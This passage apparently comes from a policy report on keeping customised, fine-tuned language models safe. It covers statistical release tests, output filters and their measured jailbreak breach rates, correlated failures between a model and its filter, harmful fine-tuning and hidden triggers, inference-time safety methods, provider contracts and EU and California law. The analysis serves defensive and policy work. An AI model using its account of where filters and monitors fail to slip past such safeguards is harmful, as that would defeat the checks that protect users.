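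They also have to agree on who keeps the held-out examples. If the customer keeps them secret, the provider can't certify the result. If the provider has them, the customer must trust it not to train on them. The provider could instead set aside a random fifth of the upload before training, but this would measure only how well the model reproduces the customer's answers. If the firm's moderators had labelled many posts wrongly, a model that learned their mistakes would score well. Posts that appear in both the training and held-out examples would also raise the score.

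Small files leave few examples for testing. A customer with 100 examples might hold back 20. If the model gets 18 of them right, the measured accuracy is 90%, but the provider can be 95% confident only that the true accuracy is above about 72%.

Improvements are harder to establish than accuracy. Suppose the base model gets 160 of 200 held-out examples right and the customised model gets 170. They disagree on 30 examples, of which the customised model gets 20 right and the base model 10. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the customised model would get at least 20 of the 30 right about 4.9% of the time. The provider can therefore just about claim, with 95% confidence, that the model has improved, but not that it has improved by five percentage points. If customers keep resubmitting until the score looks good, the test needs the same correction as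 before.

A provider could require both tests and return "No Solution Found" if a model fails either. Even for a harmless task, a strict safety limit, a small test set or a modest improvement in task performance could each leave the customer without a fine-tuned model.

### The promise that testing supports

A provider that publishes its prompt source, judge and settings can make a statistical promise about each model it tests. With a limit of 1%, the promise would be:

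"We will test the exact model we plan to serve on at least 368 new requests, drawn at random from our published source, using our published judge and settings. We will release it only if the judge finds no harmful answers. If you resubmit, we will test on a larger set of new requests. However many times you try, there is at most a 5% chance that we will release a model that would answer 1% or more of such requests harmfully, according to the same judge. If you give us a scoring rule and enough examples kept out of training, we will also report, with 95% confidence, how much better your model does than the base model on examples like those. Neither result covers other kinds of request, other settings or hidden triggers."

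## What control over serving can guarantee

A release test evaluates the customised model, but users receive only what the provider's service sends them. The provider can therefore make its promise about the service rather than the model. If the provider blocks every harmful answer, the service is safe even if the customised model complies with every harmful request.

The provider keeps the weights and runs every request on its own machines, so it can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can also monitor a customer's use over time, suspend the customer and withdraw the model. The provider loses all of these controls if it hands over the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere.

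The impossibility argument still applies when the provider controls serving. With upload A, the entirely harmful file, a filter that blocks the harmful answers also blocks the customer's task. But controlling serving lets the provider use facts that aren't in the training file, such as who is asking and what they asked before, and correct mistakes after release.

The controls may also depend on how the customer deploys the model. Microsoft filters text models on its serverless service by default, although filtering isn't available for some types of model. Customers who choose Microsoft's "managed compute" option manage the infrastructure themselves.

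### How well the best filters work

A filter is usually a classifier that scores each text, and the provider blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, whose filters target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first version of Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked requests and answers separately. In automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) still succeeded. The filters increased the computing required by 23.7%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

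*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses much less compute. The first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already calculates while generating text. A probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token on one open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combined the two scores.

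The researchers paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted a breach as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
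| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the last system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. It refused 0.05% of requests over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower. The paper compares this rate with the original 0.38%, but the older filters in its own comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

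The breach count is encouraging but small. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The count also doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through, since many attempts can belong to one unsuccessful method. A separate test on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts comes closer to measuring that share. About 1.4% of them succeeded against the best probe alone, and fewer did when the researchers combined it with the small classifier.

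### Do these figures apply to customised models?

Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters only on Anthropic's own models, none of which a customer had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is most likely to affect the probe, because the probe relies on the guarded model's internal calculations, which fine-tuning changes. A provider would have to retest the probe on each customised model and might have to retrain it. The separate classifier reads only text, so it should carry over more easily.

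*TrojanPraise* (2026) tested customised versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini through a commercial service, and the service's filters did not stop every harmful answer. The researchers could test only the model and filters together, so the result doesn't show what share of harmful answers the filters missed.

Microsoft's filters cover a wider range of ordinary harms. By default, they block requests and answers rated medium or high in severity in the same four categories Microsoft uses to screen training data. Microsoft's guide gives no error rates. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, the company trained and tested the filters in eight languages, and their quality may vary in others.

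Filtering can catch harmful answers that testing before release misses, such as those set off by hidden triggers, because a filter checks whatever the model writes, including answers to requests that nobody thought to test. But it can catch only the harms it covers, and Microsoft's four categories leave out much of emergent misalignment.

### When the model and the filter fail together

Suppose a customised model answers 2% of harmful requests harmfully, and the filter missed 5% of harmful answers in its own tests. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate for the service of

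0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This is correct only if the filter's errors are independent of the model's, so that the filter does no worse on requests where this model fails than on others. If the filter misses every harmful answer this model gives, the rate stays at 2%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Let p be the chance that the model answers a harmful request harmfully, m the chance that the filter would miss a harmful answer to that request, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. Then

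service failure rate = pm + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × m(1 − m))

| Correlation between the errors | Service failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.21 | 0.74% |
| 0.39 | 1.3% |
| 0.62, the highest possible here | 2% |

The two middle values come from studies of language models that judge text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for nine judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

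A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the nine to about 2.2. The table shows that even a moderate correlation can make the service several times less safe than multiplying failure rates would suggest. It is not an estimate for a real service, because its correlations are between judges rather than between a model and its filter.

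The same problem limits any attempt to gain safety by adding layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine add nothing. They tentatively conclude that many techniques for making models safe share causes of failure. They leave monitoring out of that analysis but consider it a promising extra layer because it works so differently from those techniques.

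How much the filter differs from the model depends on how the provider builds it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they come from one developer or share a base architecture. This is a reason for caution about a filter from the same family as the model it guards, as Anthropic's second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe and the classifier worked well, but it doesn't measure how closely either filter's errors match the model's.

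A provider can avoid assuming independence by running the 2,995-request test described earlier on the model and filter together. A pass supports a limit of 0.1% for the whole service. Testing the filter separately on the model's own harmful answers would take almost as many requests. The provider would need 59 harmful answers with no misses to show that the filter misses fewer than 5%, and a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time produces that many in about 2,950 requests.

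### "Almost surely" safe answers

A provider could try to make the model write a safe answer instead of blocking a harmful one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without changing the model's weights. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1.

Each answer starts with a safety budget d. As the model writes, a safety judge gives each token a penalty of zero or more, which the method subtracts from the budget. (The full version also discounts later penalties.) A separate task penalty measures how badly the answer does the task, and the method treats it as infinite if the safety budget runs out.

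They prove in Theorem 2 that if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. Any nonzero chance of exceeding the budget would make the average cost infinite.

The theorem takes the safety judge as given, so "safe" means whatever the judge scores as within the budget. If the judge gives bomb-making instructions a cost of zero, they count as safe under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that some way of answering has finite cost and that the system has found the best one.

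The practical version, InferenceGuard, can't search every possible answer. In the main experiments, it generated 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best quarter, and repeated. It replaced the infinite penalty with a large finite one. If it found no acceptable candidate after a second round, it continued with what it had, so it could still produce an unsafe answer.

Ji and colleagues tested their method on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-7B. They compared it with simpler methods, including one that generates many complete answers and picks the best while tracking the same safety budget.

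| Model and method | Safe answers, according to the judge | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, ordinary | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B, ordinary | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B, best of 200 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B, InferenceGuard | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard took about 65 times as long as ordinary answering on Alpaca-7B and 33 times as long on Beaver-7B. Newer hardware would shorten the waits, but few customers would accept such large slowdowns on every request. Alpaca-7B probably better represents a customised model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and 9% of its answers were still unsafe with InferenceGuard.

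These safety rates come from the same judge that guided the search, so they measure how well InferenceGuard scored with that judge. An error in the judge would affect the search and the result in the same way. Helpfulness scores rose for both models but have the same weakness. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

A provider could use far less computation by checking each finished answer and replacing any that fails the judge's check with a fixed refusal that the judge accepts. Every answer would then be safe by the judge's standard, but users might receive many refusals. InferenceGuard is valuable mainly if it finds useful safe answers where this rule would give a refusal.

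*Safety Game* (2025) treats its safety scores as noisy and falls back on a safe baseline answer when necessary. But it gets the scores by prompting the same model that wrote the answers. This could be a poor choice after harmful fine-tuning, because the training that made the answers worse may also have made the model worse at evaluating them. The provider could get the scores from the base model instead.

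### Watching use, suspending customers and withdrawing models

A filter judges one conversation at a time, but a provider can also look for patterns across a customer's requests. Suppose a customer has a model that complies with everything, and the filter misses 5% of its harmful answers independently. If the customer sends 1,000 harmful requests, about 50 harmful answers get through. If the provider suspends the account after the third blocked answer, the average falls to

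3 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.16

Suspension thus limits the number of harmful answers as well as their rate. It won't help if the filter consistently misses one kind of harmful answer, because a customer who asks only for that kind never reaches three blocks.

The same rule would be unfair to honest customers who send many requests. If the filter blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic, such a customer reaches three blocks after about 6,000 requests. A provider would have to use the share of requests blocked rather than the number, or have a person review the account before suspending it. Suspension also cuts off everyone who uses the customer's product, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

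The provider should also tell customers whether it counts violations in everything the model writes or only in what reaches users. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes filtering the training data, the users' requests and the model's answers. The model still occasionally wrote discriminatory or violent text. The customer expected the filter on answers to keep this text from users, so the service may have been safe even though the model wasn't. The customer still worried that OpenAI might act against the account.

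Withdrawal deals with a fault in the model itself. The provider can switch the customer back to the base model, which restores the earlier level of safety but removes whatever the customer gained from fine-tuning. It can't recall answers it has already sent. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them, a provider that takes three days to notice and act will have sent about 30 harmful answers. (Any notice period in the contract could add to the delay.)

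### The cost for uploads C and D

Refusal rates measured on general traffic are a poor guide to refusal rates for customers who work with harmful material every day. For upload C, the content-moderation data, a request filter can block the posts that the firm wants to label.

Suppose the firm sends 10,000 posts, of which 4,000 are hateful, and its model labels 95% of posts correctly. If the filter blocks 95% of the hateful posts and 1% of the others, it stops 3,860 posts. The model then labels about 5,833 of the remaining 6,140 correctly, which is 58% of the original 10,000. A test of the model alone would still show 95% accuracy, so the customer should measure task performance with the filters on.

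The firm could treat each block as the label "hateful", since Microsoft returns an error that names the rule involved. But the firm would then be using Microsoft's definition of hate for those posts, even though it fine-tuned a model to apply its own.

A better solution is to loosen the filter on requests and keep the one on answers, because the word "hateful" is a harmless answer. Microsoft lets customers configure the two separately. According to the late-2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, any customer could change the severity thresholds but needed approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. With the threshold at "high", the firm could label posts of medium severity, but the filter would still block the most severe ones.

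For upload D, the software-vulnerability data, the filter's categories matter as much as they did in screening. A filter that covers cybersecurity could block answers the firm needs, and Anthropic's cyber challenges, described earlier, show how large this effect can be.

Vetting is more flexible when the provider applies it to serving. The provider can give an approved security firm looser filters without training another model, and tighten them again if the firm misuses its access. However, failure rates measured with the standard filters no longer apply to that firm. With the filters fully off, the model in the earlier example returns to its 2% failure rate, and safety depends on whether the provider was right to trust the customer.

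### Putting the service promise into words

For a customer who keeps the standard settings, a provider could promise:

"While we host your model, we will run our published filters on every request and answer. Before release, we will test the model and filters together on at least 2,995 new requests, drawn at random from our published source. We will release the model only if our published judge finds that no harmful answer got past the filters. If the service would answer 0.1% or more of such requests harmfully, according to the same judge, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. If you resubmit, we will use a larger test to keep that chance below 5% across all your attempts. We will also report how well the service does your task with the filters on. If too many of your requests or answers trigger the filters, we will review your account and may suspend it or withdraw the model. If we approve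 different filter settings for you, we will repeat the test and tell you the new limit. None of this applies to copies of the weights outside our service."

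## What providers promise in writing and what the law requires

Promises about screening, training, testing and filtering help a customer only if the provider puts them in writing and has a reason to keep them. A written promise is credible only if the provider can keep it, someone else can check whether it did, and the provider faces consequences for breaking it.

A promise that meets only two of these conditions can be worth little. No provider can keep a universal promise of safety and task performance, however heavy the penalty. A provider can keep a promise to test every model, but outsiders can't tell whether the test was serious if they see neither the prompts nor the results. If the customer has no claim under the contract, the provider may face no penalty for breaking a promise, even one that everyone can check.

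### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI makes promises to business customers in a contract, extra terms for particular services, and technical guides. In the May 2025 version of the contract, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise provides them "as is". It doesn't guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements or that it will correct defects. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, so some of these terms may have changed.

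The warranty could apply to safety testing. If OpenAI's fine-tuning guide counts as documentation, a customer whose model never got the release test described there could claim that OpenAI broke the contract. A customer whose model passed the test and then gave harmful answers would have a much weaker claim, because OpenAI promised only to test the model. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their use.

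OpenAI promises nothing about task performance. Under the 2025 contract, the customer alone is responsible for judging whether the model's answers are accurate and suitable.

OpenAI offers an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else makes a claim against them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, it covers claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. It doesn't cover a claim from someone who followed dangerous advice. It also doesn't apply if the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features, or had no right to use the fine-tuning file that led to the infringing output. A customer who collected upload B, the maths problems with harmful pairs mixed in, from the web without reading it might lose the indemnity for that last reason.

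OpenAI's older *Business terms* excluded infringement claims that arose from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. The new wording seems more favorable to customers who fine-tune, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the old exclusion applied to claims about OpenAI's services rather than about output. Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced similar indemnities for some of their AI services in 2023, and those also concern intellectual property rather than harmful answers.

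For most other breaches, the 2025 contract caps OpenAI's liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a customer pays $2,000 a month, and its customised model gives a user advice that leads to a $500,000 claim. To recover anything from OpenAI, the customer must show that OpenAI broke the contract, for example by skipping the safety test. Even then, it would normally get at most $24,000, or less than 5% of the claim. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

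If the user makes the claim against OpenAI instead, the customer may have to pay all of it. The customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to the customer's applications and content, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities.

### What Microsoft promises

Microsoft does not charge for a fine-tuning run if either the training data or the finished model fails a safety check. OpenAI's guide mentions no such waiver, and its 2025 contract makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the contract provides otherwise.

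The waiver is fair to honest customers, such as the content-moderation firm with upload C, whose file the check may flag by mistake. But Microsoft gives up its fee only when the test finds a problem, so the waiver doesn't penalise it for serving an unsafe model that passes. The waiver also makes it cheaper to resubmit a model until it passes by luck. Microsoft would have a stronger reason to test well if it refunded customers whose models passed and later proved to exceed the limit.

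Outsiders also have little to check. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces in the customer's chosen region, doesn't store training data for the evaluations, and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects customers' data, but if a customer disputes a failure or a regulator asks why a dangerous model passed, there are no detailed results to review. With the customer's consent, Microsoft could keep the test prompts, the model's answers and the judge's scores without keeping the training file.

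Other commitments depend on the type of service. Microsoft designed its Developer Tier for trying out fine-tuned models, and it comes with no service-level agreement (a commitment on matters such as uptime) and no guarantee about where data stays. Microsoft tells customers who need those to use its standard or global service.

Microsoft hosts models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, but each model's developer sets its licence terms and price. A customer therefore has to read both companies' terms to find out who promises what. Microsoft's guide to its safety evaluation covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so a customer who fine-tunes another developer's model can't assume that the same check applies.

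Microsoft may serve a customised model for longer than OpenAI. In a post from before April 2026, Microsoft said it would stop serving customised GPT-4o models on March 31, 2027. For GPT-4.1, it planned to end training when the base model retires and keep serving customised versions for another year.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service has tested its promises about availability. The service opened in August 2023, and OpenAI says thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024.

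OpenAI is closing it in three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a customised model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email OpenAI sent developers to explain the decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the quoted passage.

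OpenAI promised to keep serving existing customised models until it retires their base models. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on customising GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired it. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet set a retirement date for GPT-4.1, and said they expected six months' notice.

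OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. When it announced the end of customised GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models, it gave customers from April 22 to October 23, 2026.

On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and every customised version of these models on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice, and that OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for it. Customers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI relied on the exception in its policy or gave less notice than it had promised.

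A customer who starts training one of these models just before the January 6 cutoff will be able to use it for little more than a week before OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI can still claim to have kept its word, because it promised to serve customised models for as long as their base models and never said how long that would be.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. According to Digital Matters, it costs less per token than any of the four retiring models, but customers won't be able to retrain on any OpenAI base model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. Others can take their training data to another provider. Sawers notes that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and that Anthropic's Claude can still be fine-tuned through Amazon's AI service, Bedrock.

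Because the weights stay with OpenAI, a customer who moves has to train a new model and pay to test it again.

### Which of these promises are credible?

The table applies the three conditions to the main promises from both companies.

| Promise | Can the provider keep it? | Can others check it? | What does breaking it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests each customised model and blocks failures | Yes | Partly, because customers see which categories failed but not the prompts or thresholds | Possibly a claim for breach of warranty, up to 12 months' fees |
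| OpenAI serves customised models until it retires the base model | Yes, and it chooses the date | Yes | Possibly the same kind of claim |
| OpenAI gives six months' notice | Yes, with exceptions | Partly, because the dates are public but the reasons may not be | Possibly the same kind of claim |
| OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims over output | Yes | Yes, once someone makes a claim | Potentially the full cost of the claim |
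| Microsoft blocks models that fail its test | Yes | Hardly, because it records only the verdict | Its guide names no penalty |
| Microsoft waives the charge after a failed check | Yes | Yes, on the customer's bill | The fee it should have waived |

The missing promises matter more for the Developer Tier and partner models. Microsoft gives no uptime figure for the Developer Tier, so customers can't hold it to one. For a partner's model, the promises depend on the licence written by the model's developer.

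OpenAI's indemnity meets all three conditions best and puts the most money at stake. To make its safety promises equally credible, a provider would need to accept a similar cost for breaking them. It could, for example, agree to pay a fixed sum if it served a model without running the promised test. This would expose the provider to much less risk than unlimited liability for everything the model writes, and the customer wouldn't have to prove how much harm the missing test caused.

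### What an outside audit could add

Such a payment would work only if someone could find out whether the provider had skipped the test. Publishing the test prompts would let attackers train models to pass the test, but an outside auditor could inspect the prompts in confidence.

OpenAI already has independent auditors review its security controls, and under the 2025 contract a customer can ask for a copy of the latest report once a year. These audits cover the protection of data and systems, not whether customised models refuse harmful requests. The customer must also keep the report confidential, and so can't use it to reassure the public.

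An auditor could check a promise to test every model by drawing a random sample of served models and looking for a complete test record for each. As with release tests, if all 59 models in a sample had complete records, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of served models lack one.

But a provider could keep perfect records of a poor test, so the auditor should also rerun some tests with new prompts and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The provider would probably choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. A public authority with its own power to inspect models wouldn't have that incentive.

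### How the EU divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the systems that companies build with them. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", as defined in the Act, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

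A customer who modifies a model can become a provider under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold for the computing used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model. Developers of closed models often keep the original figure secret, so the Commission also set fallback thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, generally cover only the modification.

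Hardly any customer of a hosted service will do enough training to become a provider. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer then trains all the model's weights on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for three epochs. The customer's job processes 15 million tokens and takes roughly a millionth of the original computing. It would have to be more than 300,000 times as large to reach the threshold.

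The amount of computing is also a poor measure of safety. The 10-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would fall far below the Commission's threshold. The threshold spares small businesses a model developer's paperwork, but it also lets a customer make a model much more dangerous without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

It is less clear who has modified the model when the customer chooses the data and another company does the training. If OpenAI trains its own GPT-4.1 on a customer's file, there is a good argument that OpenAI remains responsible for the result as the model's provider. If Microsoft trains a Meta model on the same file, Meta built the model, Microsoft changed it, and the customer decided how it would change. That job still uses far less computing than the threshold, so the Act's duties for model providers may not cover the change at all.

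The customer can still have duties for the system it builds. If it uses the customised model to screen job applicants, for example, the system will probably count as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, their providers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. A company that changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the same duties. Upload C's moderation tool is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so that customer would have far fewer duties.

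#### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

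These powers give providers a much stronger reason to comply than a claim limited to 12 months' fees. But the Commission enforces the duties in the Act, not providers' promises to customers, so it can fine a provider for skipping an advertised test only if skipping it also breaks the Act.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and will remove it from its API in January 2027, more than six months before that deadline.

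### California's approach

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) relies more on what companies promise. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars false or misleading statements about those risks.

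A large developer that included its fine-tuning checks in its published framework could therefore face a penalty for skipping them. The risk of a penalty would make the promise more credible. However, the developer decides how much to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

The law is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A customised model that writes hate speech or recommends the wrong dose of a drug would normally fall outside this definition. Ordinary customers also use far too little computing power to count as developers under the law.

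### Should providers carry more of the responsibility?

In their January 2024 brief for policymakers, Henderson and colleagues argue that model developers must invest more in preventing fine-tuning from weakening safety, since none of the measures then available could guarantee that it wouldn't. The damage from ordinary datasets supports this view, because a customer has no obvious way to foresee it, while the provider controls the training and can test the result.

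They don't want to leave everything to developers, so they also advise policymakers to focus on how people use customised models and on sharing information and reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

The case for leaving responsibility with customers is clearest in OpenAI's contract, which makes the customer responsible for its input, for every use of the output, and for deciding whether the output is suitable. The customer knows things that the provider doesn't, such as who will use the model and what happens if it is wrong. And if providers had to pay for every harmful answer, they might refuse files like upload D, the software-vulnerability data, or charge much more for training on them. (OpenAI's closure isn't evidence of this, because the company gave other reasons.)

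Henderson and colleagues describe a related argument that OpenAI has made in response to regulators' concerns about risk. OpenAI argues that a general model isn't high-risk if its provider rules out high-risk uses in its guidelines, regularly checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues reply that customisation undermines this argument, because fine-tuning can remove the precautions it relies on.

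That reply is convincing for damage that happens during training, but it doesn't make the provider the best judge of how a customer uses a model. It makes more sense to divide responsibility by what each side can control. The provider would be responsible for the checks it advertises and for serving the exact model it tested, and the customer for its right to use the data, the accuracy its task requires, and how it uses the model.

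Upload B is a hard case for this division if the customer collected the 50 harmful pairs by accident. The customer could have found them by reading the file, but the provider's safety test was more likely than the customer's maths test to reveal the damage. Under terms like OpenAI's in 2025, the customer would still be mostly responsible for a claim from an injured user.
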